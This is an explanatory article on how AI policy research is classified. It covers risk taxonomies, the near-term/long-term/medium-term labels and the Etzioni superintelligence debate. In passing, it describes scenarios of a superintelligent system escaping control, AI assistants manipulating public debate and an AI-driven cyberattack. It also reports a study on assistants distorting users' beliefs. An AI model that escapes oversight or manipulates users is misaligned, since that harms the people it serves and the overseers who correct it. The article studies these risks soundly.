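# Classifying AI policy research: time horizon, scope and type of intervention

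## What AI policy research is and why people classify it

AI policy research is meant to inform the decisions that governments, companies and other institutions make about artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of AI governance, which includes the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of studying and changing them. Lawyers, economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists contribute to the research, and since at least 2017 some of them have tried to sort the field's questions into categories.

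Neither "AI policy" nor "AI governance" has a settled meaning. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of terminology from the Institute for Law & AI, lists five definitions of "AI governance" as a set of tools and three as a field of study. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage used "societal" because companies and other bodies make policy too, and "practice" to include the officials who carry out policies as well as the researchers who propose them. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an early agenda for the field, defined it more narrowly as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. Dafoe also distinguished governance, which deals with the institutions around AI,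 from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building it.

Whether the definition is broad or narrow affects what counts as AI policy research. Brundage lists liability for driverless cars as an AI policy issue, but under Dafoe's wording it is a marginal case at most. LawAI cites a finding by Murdick and others that the choice of definition for "AI research" affects the measures used to compare states and laboratories, and therefore which country appears to be ahead. The broad sense is safer for comparing classifications, because a narrow one would settle in advance some of the points on which they differ.

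### Four example questions

Four questions give an idea of the range:

- (A) Who is liable when a chatbot harms a child?
- (B) How will algorithmic scoring in hiring and policing affect inequality over fifty years?
- (C) How could states verify a limit on training the largest AI models?
- (D) Who should control AI that outperforms human experts at every task?

Question A is already before American courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company sold ChatGPT as safe although its design put children at serious risk. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company and alleged that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots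 become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* recounts that OpenAI denied responsibility in an earlier case, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in August 2025. Policy work has followed the lawsuits. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law should hold chatbot companies to a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

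Question B is about algorithmic scoring, which means using software to rate people, such as job applicants or possible offenders. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) thought researchers were at risk of neglecting whether injustices from algorithms already in use could have lasting or even irreversible effects on inequality. Question B is a concrete version of that concern.

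Early forms of questions C and D appear in Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe asked to what extent outsiders could observe whether an AI system has the properties of a safe one, because otherwise states could check an agreement only through intrusive inspections. Question C raises the same problem for a cap on training, the computing-heavy process that produces a model. Question D comes from the part of the agenda on "ideal governance", which covers what institutions people would build for advanced AI if they could cooperate, and whose values those institutions should serve.

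### Research, risks and laws

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for placing items in them. In writing about AI, the items may be research questions, risks or laws, and readers often mistake a classification of one for a classification of another.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides the main taxonomy of risks. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them in two ways. The "causal" scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The "domain" scheme sorts risks by type of harm, with 24 subdomains such as leaks of private data or cyberattacks.

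The usual starting point for laws and policies is AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), which used the archive to build a question-answering system, counts 947 documents in it. Each is listed with its issuing authority, sector, type and date, and tagged with the risks and interventions it covers. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how much attention 684 US federal documents from the archive give to 24 risks and 14 economic sectors.

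LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, contains one of the most complete classifications of AI policy research itself. It groups studies and proposals by what they contribute to solving the governance problem.

Part of the confusion comes from shared category names. Hung and colleagues sorted laws using the repository's list of risks, so their work and the repository both use the label "multi-agent risks" (harms from many AI systems interacting). It appears in 7% of the risk frameworks and only rarely in the federal documents. These low counts don't show that few people study the subject. Slattery and colleagues collected broad frameworks and left out papers devoted to a single category of risk, so a large specialist literature on multi-agent risks could exist without affecting the 7% figure.

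The lawsuits over chatbots show the same problem. The state attorneys general rely on consumer law, which applies to every product. AGORA covers documents that address AI directly and typically leaves out general laws, and Hung and colleagues narrowed the set further to federal documents. So the law that might decide question A in those eight cases is outside their classification. The documents give finance and healthcare less attention than experts' ratings of those sectors' vulnerability would suggest, but Hung and colleagues do not infer that either sector lacks adequate rules.

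### What a taxonomy of research is for

The most obvious reason to classify AI policy research is that there is now so much of it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance papers, found that their number was growing rapidly but that the field still lacked a systematic synthesis across its domains. Dafoe warned in 2018, when the literature was far smaller, that a newcomer could need several months to get up to speed. A good classification shortens that time. Maas lists this as one of the aims of the review for LawAI, along with helping people avoid repeating others' work and making rival policy proposals easier to compare.

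Some duplication occurs because researchers use terms differently. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which refers in one framework to the risk that a model leaks personal data from its training material and in another to freedom from government surveillance. Two groups can use the same word for years without noticing that they work on different problems, or use different words without noticing that they work on the same one. Categories with written definitions make these mismatches visible.

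Researchers also use taxonomies to look for gaps, meaning questions that get less work than they deserve, and to decide what to work on next. A taxonomy gives them a list of candidates, but a question's place in it doesn't show how important, tractable or neglected the question is, or whether a particular researcher is well placed to answer it. Dafoe's agenda divides the field into clusters but deliberately does not rank them, and instead recommends that researchers weigh these factors for each question.

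There is no settled set of categories for AI policy research. Prunkl and Whittlestone say the natural options are to divide it by theme, by sector (such as medicine or the military) or by academic discipline. But they add that AI's effects cut across all of these, so it may be worth dividing research by the priorities and assumptions behind it. People attempt this when they call an issue "near-term" or "long-term".

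### Four tests of a taxonomy

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, give a formal definition. A taxonomy T is a set of n dimensions, and each dimension D_i is a set of k_i characteristics:

T = {D_i, i = 1, …, n | D_i = {C_ij, j = 1, …, k_i; k_i ≥ 2}}

Under a strict definition of a taxonomy, every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The causal scheme for AI risks has this form, with three dimensions (entity, intent and timing) and three characteristics in each. This gives 27 possible combinations, and each risk that the coders could place has one of them. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) describes taxonomies more loosely, as systems that help researchers think about phenomena through their dimensions and characteristics.

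The formal definition implies that categories should not overlap and that together they should cover everything. A taxonomy used for counting also needs clear rules for placing items, and people who apply those rules separately should agree on the placements.

Classification schemes often lack clear rules. Nickerson and colleagues examined 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies, and for 30 of them could not identify how the categories were developed. The scoring guide that Hung and colleagues used is an example of clear rules. A document scores 1 on a risk if it never mentions the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. To prevent a likely mistake, the guide also specifies that a text describing governance structures does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains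 how those structures might fail.

The first rule for classifying research has to settle which studies count as AI policy research. Business Standard describes an experimental study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how readily 11 AI models endorse what their users already think. The study bears on question A, but whether it counts as AI policy research depends on the test used. One test is whether the researchers meant to inform a decision, which requires a coder to judge their intentions. The LawAI review instead asks whether the work helps to answer part of the governance puzzle, so it includes studies that were not meant to inform a decision. Both tests are defensible, but they produce literatures of different sizes.

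Overlap is easiest to see in the repository's domain scheme, which explicitly allows it. Suppose a teenager grows attached to a chatbot over several months and the chatbot then encourages self-harm. This case fits both the subdomain for exposure to harmful content, which includes content that encourages action, and the subdomain for emotional dependence on AI systems. The overlap helps people looking up related risks, since they can find the case under either subdomain, but it complicates adding up totals because the categories' shares can sum to more than 100%.

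Slattery and colleagues report that they could place 86% of the 1,725 risks in the causal scheme and 87% in the domain scheme. Most of the rest were too vague or did not fit their definition of a risk. But a scheme can reach high coverage by putting risks that fit nowhere else in an "other" category. In the causal scheme, 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their cause and 25% have "other" as their timing. These categories combine mixed cases with cases where the original text did not specify the cause or timing.

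Two people classifying papers can often agree by chance. If two coders each file 90% of papers under "present-day AI" and 10% under "future AI", they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of papers even if they sorted at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If coders with the same 90/10 split agree on 85% of papers, their kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is barely better than chance.

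Reliability is the least tested aspect of classifications of AI material. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether outside users can sort new risks reliably. The project that produced the scores for Hung and colleagues compared human experts with several language models on only six documents, then used the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the whole archive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports an automated classification of 883 AGORA documents, which its research team spot-checked by hand against the archive's own tags. Spot checks catch gross errors, but they do not give a rate of agreement that a reader could use to judge whether a small difference between two categories is real.

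### Why a scheme can serve one purpose and fail another

The tests can conflict, as Nickerson and colleagues admit. They want a taxonomy to be concise enough to remember but detailed enough to tell objects apart. Dafoe concedes in the preface to his agenda that it may disappoint because it is neither brief nor complete. The right balance depends on what the scheme is for. Nickerson and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of classifying the same computers, neither of which is the correct one. A buyer who cares about processing power needs categories based on processors and memory, while one who cares about everyday use needs categories based on the interface and how many programs can run at once.

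The same goes for research. Maas estimates that the LawAI review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its topics, partly because so much of it is unpublished. That matters little to a student who wants an introduction to the literature, but a funder who finds an empty heading and concludes that nobody works on the topic could be badly wrong, since the work may exist in unpublished drafts. Sorting by academic discipline would help a university decide whom to hire, and coders would probably agree on most papers, but it wouldn't help the funder see which questions have the highest stakes.

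A category can pass all four tests and still fail to serve its purpose. LawAI's survey of terminology describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold, initially 195 million theoretical operations per second. The rule was clear, put every computer on one side or the other, and left inspectors little room to disagree. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the countries they targeted.

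## What near-term and long-term mean

Researchers commonly divide AI policy research by time. In an early version of this division, Brundage (2017) described short-term AI policy as dealing with issues society is "grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias, automated surveillance and fairly small-scale job losses. Long-term AI policy deals with issues that arise only, or much more, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today", such as safety risks from human-level or superintelligent AI and the geopolitical instability it might cause. Later writers usually use "near-term" to mean the same as "short-term".

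The short-term definition is based on when an issue arises, while the long-term definition is based on how advanced the AI is. Brundage adds that long-term issues will have very long-lasting consequences. Because the definitions use different criteria, an issue can meet both or neither. Automated surveillance is on the short-term list, but it also meets the long-term definition because better AI would make it a much bigger issue. A problem that first appears ten years from now, with AI no better than today's, meets neither definition.

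Brundage's use of the word "today" is also a problem, because the same question can move from long-term to short-term as time passes. Question A is about chatbots far more advanced than those of 2017, so on that wording it was a long-term issue then and is a short-term issue now.

Brundage warned that the distinction was "not very solid". If many people were overestimating how long advanced AI would take, long-term issues might arise sooner than they expected. The most severe economic problems might also take longer to appear than the safety problems. A good enough forecast of timing would resolve both concerns, but it would not resolve the mismatch between the criteria people use to separate near-term from long-term issues, which Prunkl and Whittlestone took up in 2020.

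### Four dimensions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone compared published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that even a single author, such as Brundage, sometimes used different criteria for the two terms. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had written of "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain", which mixes how far off an issue is with how well anyone understands it. A 2016 White House report referred to the long-term concerns of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, as if no other AI issue could be long-term.

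They concluded that the labels stand for clusters of properties, and they separated four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the research is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it is about AI's immediate effects on society or about effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether it sticks to issues that people understand fairly well or takes on speculative ones.
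- **Extremity:** whether it covers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

AI capability and the timing, certainty and stakes of AI's effects are all matters of degree. AI could improve in many ways before it came anywhere near AGI, and each stage could raise its own problems. Effects five or ten years off are neither immediate nor remote. Some topics also combine fairly high stakes with a fairly firm basis in current trends, so researchers don't have to choose between high stakes and certainty. Using only two labels requires a cutoff on each dimension, and the definitions that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote rarely specify one.

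"Near-term" and "long-term" can reasonably refer to either capabilities or impacts, since both relate to time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity, which don't relate to time, as motives for choosing a topic. The foundation Open Philanthropy, for instance, said it was interested in advanced AI because it favoured developments that would affect "more people and more deeply". The AI researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody knows enough to work on the problem productively. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between extreme stakes and solid knowledge may be a central cause of the division among researchers.

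However, groups can study the same topic for different reasons. One group may study present-day systems because it puts living people first, another because it thinks advanced AI is too far off to predict, and another because it thinks today's problems are as serious as any that will follow. The label "near-term" fits all three but doesn't show what they disagree about. The same moral belief can also lead people to different topics. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who gives priority to the worst off to work on fairness and social justice. MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this belief could also lead to work on preventing human extinction if, for example, the person counted an early death as worse than the injustices in question.

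To show that the two time-related dimensions are distinct, Prunkl and Whittlestone drew a plot with capabilities from left to right and impacts from bottom to top. They put AI Now, a research institute at New York University, in the bottom left corner (current systems, immediate effects). They put the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, along the top because it studied long-term effects of AI at every level of capability. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge covered a much wider area of the plot. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research mainly in the upper left, where fairly near-term systems have medium- to long-term effects, and said they had chosen that area because others had neglected it.

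These placements are informed guesses. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave no rule for placing an organisation and cited a single document for most of them, so other researchers might have placed them differently. They acknowledged that placing an issue on the plot requires assumptions about unsettled questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity's survival, and hoped that people would debate those assumptions. The plot works well as a tool for discussion, but it would need coding rules before anyone could use it to count papers.

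### What Baum's six dimensions add

A few months later, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) listed six dimensions along which people separate near-term from long-term AI. Two of the names it shares with the earlier list of four have different meanings in the two lists.

| Baum's dimension | What makes AI near-term | Closest match in Prunkl and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|
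| Chronology | It belongs to the years before some date | None |
| Feasibility | It is already feasible | Capabilities, in part |
| Certainty | Developers clearly can build it | Certainty, but about effects and issues |
| Capability | It is the least capable | Capabilities |
| Impacts | It has the mildest effects | Extremity |
| Urgency | It needs attention soonest | None |

"Impacts" is the term most likely to mislead, because Prunkl and Whittlestone use it for how far ahead the effects lie and Baum uses it for how large they are. "Long-term with respect to impacts" therefore means different things in the two papers.

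Chronology is the most useful addition because it separates when AI is built or used from how advanced it is. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe capabilities as a kind of time horizon, which is reasonable only as long as more advanced AI is further away. Baum noted that some surveys of AI researchers gave early dates for human-level AI. If those were right, "long-term" AI could arrive within 25 years. Less advanced AI could also stay in use for decades, as older military technology has. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and the air force plans to fly it through the 2050s, and a 2016 report found US nuclear weapon systems still running on floppy disks from the 1970s. An algorithm installed in a B-52H today could still be in use thirty years from now, so AI with near-term capabilities could still matter in the long term.

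Baum also distinguished three ways to add up AI's impacts. They are easier to compare in symbols. Let I(s, t) be the size of the effect that AI from period s has on society in period t. The first method compares each period's AI by its effects on its own period, and Baum supposes that

I(near, near) < I(mid, mid) < I(long, long).

The second method gives less weight to later effects, or none, either because only people alive now count morally or because the analyst applies a discount rate, as economists often do. At 3% a year, a harm fifty years away counts for about 23% of the same harm today. The third method adds up everything a period's AI does from then on, so that the total for near-term AI is

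I(near, near) + I(near, mid) + I(near, long).

Baum acknowledged the merits of the other two methods but adopted the first. This matters for question B, on the effects of algorithmic scoring over fifty years, because only the third method includes I(near, long), the lasting effects of current systems. Even a list of six dimensions can omit those effects if its author uses one of the other methods.

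For the rest of the paper, Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility (it exists or has a clear path to being built) and long-term AI by capability (it has at least human-level general intelligence). This is the same mismatch as Brundage's, but Baum adopted it knowingly and pointed out that it blurs the chronology. The definitions follow the way people argue. Baum's "presentists", who favour attention to existing AI, tend to appeal to feasibility, certainty and urgency, while "futurists", who favour attention to radically transformative AI, appeal to capability and impacts. Baum found few people who argued from dates, and named Oren Etzioni as an exception.

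### The Etzioni exchange

In March 2016 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, sent a survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

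Etzioni presented this as evidence against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that such a system could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni wrote that more than 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and that few experts therefore saw AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review.

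The two sides hardly disagreed about dates. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that the experts in his own surveys gave too little probability to late arrival, and that his book's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell also objected that Etzioni's survey never asked about danger. When Bostrom's asked, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

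Both sides could accept the date, so the step from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat" needs another premise. One possible premise is that distant harms matter less. Dafoe and Russell argued against this by comparing the risk to climate change, whose worst effects also lie decades ahead. Another is that nobody can do anything useful so early. Against this they could say only that Bostrom had explained why work should begin well in advance, and that expert forecasts sometimes fail. Their example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. Etzioni did not return to the 25-year horizon in his printed response.

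Prunkl and Whittlestone also concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom differed mainly about how important and how tractable it was to work on superhuman AI at that time. The argument from distance still appears in this form. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to two speakers the argument that if the danger is centuries away, present action is unlikely to affect it and later generations will be better placed to act. The date matters in that argument because of what it implies about tractability. Someone who accepted the date but thought that early work on safety would help could reject the conclusion.

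### Where the four questions fall

All four example questions fit on the plot of capabilities against impacts, though two of them cover more than a single point.

| Question | AI involved | When the effects fall | Brundage's definitions | Place on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liability for chatbot harm | Current | Now | Short-term | Bottom left |
| B. Algorithmic scoring and inequality | Current | Over fifty years | Neither fits | From bottom left to top left |
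| C. Verifying a training limit | The largest current models and their successors | As long as the limit lasts | Mostly long-term | Middle to right |
| D. Control of superhuman AI | Far more advanced | From its arrival onwards | Long-term | Far right |

Question C is hard to place from left to right because its object and purpose differ. Inspectors would have to check data centres and chips that exist now, but states would mostly want a limit because of what later models might do. Classifying C by object would move it to the left, and classifying it by purpose would move it to the right. The height of question D depends on a forecast. If AI that outperforms experts at everything is fifty years away, all its effects belong at the top of the plot. If it is three years away, the first effects belong near the bottom and only the lasting ones at the top.

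Question B is the clearest example of what the labels leave out. Algorithmic bias is on Brundage's short-term list, but a short-term project on hiring software would be about how regulators should treat the products now on sale, while B is about how half a century of such scoring affects people's incomes and prospects. B is not long-term on Brundage's definition either, because nothing in it requires more advanced AI. It combines the ordinary technology of short-term issues with the lasting consequences that Brundage associates with long-term ones.

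Some of B will drift to the right as scoring software improves over fifty years. But old software can stay in service, as the bomber in Baum's example shows, and its effects can outlast it. Someone whom a scoring system shuts out of a first job at 20 may still earn less at 50, long after the employer has replaced the system.

### Work on long-run effects since 2020

Prunkl and Whittlestone called the upper left of their plot neglected, giving as examples the concern about inequality behind question B and the effect on privacy norms of applications that need large amounts of data. Two years later, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviewed what researchers had written about lasting changes in science, cooperation, power, values and "epistemics", meaning how societies form and share knowledge.

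Since then, the best-known work has tried to connect ordinary harms with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a catastrophe comes abruptly, typically from a single superintelligent system that escapes control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI systems cause many smaller, local disruptions, which spread through linked parts of the economy, politics and the military and amplify one another. These gradually leave society less able to correct further disruptions, until some triggering event causes a collapse that it can't reverse.

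Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, manipulation by AI assistants has degraded public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI application in the story would have been an existential threat by itself.

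One objection to the hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but the hypothesis also requires permanent damage, and economies and supply chains largely recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that people can at least use the model to work out what to monitor. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. The paper describes a possible path to catastrophe but does not estimate how likely it is.

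Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. The less visible reason is that these systems need people. Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms depend on humans as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to follow orders.

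If AI takes over those roles, that dependence ends. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. They expect the losses to reinforce each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. This would ease the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it and have less leverage if it stopped serving them. Even if no AI system seizes power, humans could permanently lose the ability to influence their own institutions.

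This work belongs near the top of the plot, well to the right of current systems, because the AI in its argument is a more competitive substitute for people in almost every social role, which today's systems are not. "Gradual" describes how AI reaches that level and how people lose influence, neither of which needs a sudden leap in technology. Kasirzadeh's scenario is further to the left, since it needs only widespread assistants and agents, but it too relies on AI somewhat beyond the systems of 2024.

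Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both scenarios for leaving out people's reactions, arguing that they extrapolate technical trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against earlier inventions or redirected them, and AI's path could branch or reverse for the same reason. The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers would also use their wealth to influence politics and culture. This gives reason to expect that resistance would be difficult, but doesn't show that it would fail. Jedlička's criticism applies more strongly to question B, because courts and legislatures will have fifty years to respond to scoring systems, and a forecast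 that assumes their behaviour won't change is unlikely to be right.

Evidence from systems in use is only starting to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these cases more favourably than average. The researchers don't know why the rate rose, but note that the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed.

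Sharma and colleagues link their findings to gradual disempowerment. They suggest that people who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, and that if the assistants distort their users' judgments, important work will drift away from human values. The data can't show whether this happens because they consist of single conversations and don't track users from one year to the next. The study itself therefore belongs in the bottom left of the plot.

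Social media offers a longer record. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy framework on AI and culture, claims that recommendation algorithms, which are primitive by current standards, caused lasting harm and that within a decade they radicalised political debate, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. If so, they would be a clear case of simple AI with long-run effects. However, the source cited for those effects within a decade is from 2014, so it can't have documented later elections. The claim may be true, but it needs better evidence.

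The body of theory about long-run effects has grown considerably since 2020, and most of it assumes systems more capable than those that existed when it was written. These works provide mechanisms and scenarios, but no measurements, for the narrower topic that Prunkl and Whittlestone singled out, the effects of existing systems decades later. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can yet observe the fifty-year effects of a five-year-old system.

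### Whether to keep the two labels

The best argument for keeping the labels is that the dimensions usually go together. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly agree, noting that people who want to study very large effects may have to accept speculative questions. If AI capable of transforming society is far off and poorly understood, while present systems have modest effects that fade, then "long-term" conveys capability, date, uncertainty and scale in one word, and readers seldom misunderstand it. Brundage defended the labels on roughly these grounds, as a "useful preliminary distinction" that matched the common view that human-level AI was unlikely very soon but would have lasting and transformative effects if it came.

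The argument is stronger if very little belongs in the upper left of the plot. Brundage thought that most policy decisions about narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks) were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting effects in themselves. MichaelA raised this point with Prunkl and Whittlestone, and could not see how current algorithms would cause injustices or changes in privacy norms that lasted for centuries. If they can't, the two labels don't need to cover such effects.

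Some of this disagreement is about how many years count as "long". MichaelA took "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and guessed that Prunkl and Whittlestone might have meant decades or a century or two. On the larger scale, the fifty years in question B is very short, and MichaelA would not be very concerned if questions like it got limited attention. A government planning its pension system would consider fifty years long-term. Two readers who both apply "long-term" to impacts can therefore still misunderstand each other, and stating the number of years would remove the confusion.

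The remaining disagreement is about causes. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated University of Cambridge article, suggests that biased algorithms could entrench discrimination and, combined with unemployment and the growing power of technology companies, "lock in" extreme inequality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses economic theories of path dependence to explain how a lock-in might work. Early chance events can set a system's course, and inefficient institutions survive because changing them costs too much. For example, an employer that has built its recruitment around a scoring tool may keep the tool after its faults are well known. The same work lists the long-term social effects of training AI on values chosen by its developers as an unanswered question. These mechanisms make effects over decades quite plausible,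 but they are much weaker evidence for effects over centuries, so MichaelA's doubt about the longer scale remains.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are a poor way to settle whether only advanced AI has lasting effects. A researcher who assumes that it does, and sorts papers into two categories on that basis, has no category for evidence to the contrary. Papers on the lasting effects of simple systems will end up under "near-term", where readers interested in long-run effects won't look for them.

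Kasirzadeh objects more radically that if social harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, separating them from existential risks is "epistemically unsound", because researchers on each side will miss the connection. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies this to declining shared prosperity and poorer learning, which may look short-term but could set off a chain of destabilising effects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms when defining the field. Kasirzadeh's objection depends on the accumulative hypothesis, though, and someone who finds that hypothesis improbable can reasonably keep the division. Whatever one's view of catastrophe, the Etzioni exchange shows that people who take "long-term" to refer to a date will misjudge an argument that rests on the size of the stakes.

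The terms remain in use, but their meanings vary. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, and urge people to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that the AI entrepreneur Aidan Gomez used "long-term risks" interchangeably with "existential threats" and "doomsday scenarios", and contrasted them with "immediate" ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies both labels to effects of the same technology, neither of them existential. The short-term example is a hospital adopting AI diagnosis without adequate checks, and the long-term example is a medical department reorganising its work around AI, with less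 human oversight.

Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to clarify the two terms rather than give up the words. They wanted researchers to say whether they mean the time of the effects or the level of the technology, and to state the beliefs behind their choice of topic. They praised Dafoe for stating that his agenda focuses on extreme risks from advanced AI, but thought he could have explained the reasons more fully. Following this advice takes little effort. "The effects over fifty years of scoring systems now in use" is longer than "near-term" or "long-term", but it makes clear what question B is about.

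## The medium term as a separate category

Question B fits neither "near-term" nor "long-term", and one remedy is to add a third category. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) proposed a "medium term" between immediate and existential concerns. They were starting an AI project at UCLA's law school and wanted a neglected subject where experience with earlier technologies, such as energy and the internet, would help.

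They saw two clusters of existing work. The larger one dealt with AI already in use or about to be, and with familiar legal and social concerns such as liability, bias and privacy. The other dealt with the existential risks of superintelligence. Scholars wrote about these risks less often, but the press covered them so prominently that researchers who studied immediate risks at first struggled to get similar attention. Effects of intermediate timing and size were studied less, although work on job losses, social scoring and autonomous weapons covered some of them.

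Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, attributed the gap to academic habits. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are often comfortable with speculation, and superintelligence lends itself to elegant theory. Researchers in most other disciplines frown on speculation and prefer evidence from the past or present. Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in a research-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, added that researchers lack good methods for studying the medium term. They can examine evidence of immediate effects, and they can theorise about superintelligence by stipulating what the technology does, assuming that it overwhelms all social and political conditions, and deducing the rest. Medium-term outcomes, however, depend on people's choices about technology that may not exist yet. The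 paper therefore proposed studying the people and organisations that develop and use AI, including their interests, their capabilities and how they respond to one another.

Nobody in these projects counted papers, and Parson and colleagues admitted that generalising about such a varied field was risky. A year later, Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* identified only two publications that explicitly treated medium-term AI as a topic, both by Parson and co-authors. This suggests that the label was rare, though the work may not have been, since Baum also found many papers that touched on medium-term topics without using the term.

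### Two boundaries

The boundary with the near term depends on whose decisions AI is making. According to Parson and colleagues, current applications fit into decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make. For example, a firm sells an AI product to its customers, or software advises or replaces a doctor, a driver or a court. They saw this pattern as a historical accident, reflecting what is easiest to build and sell.

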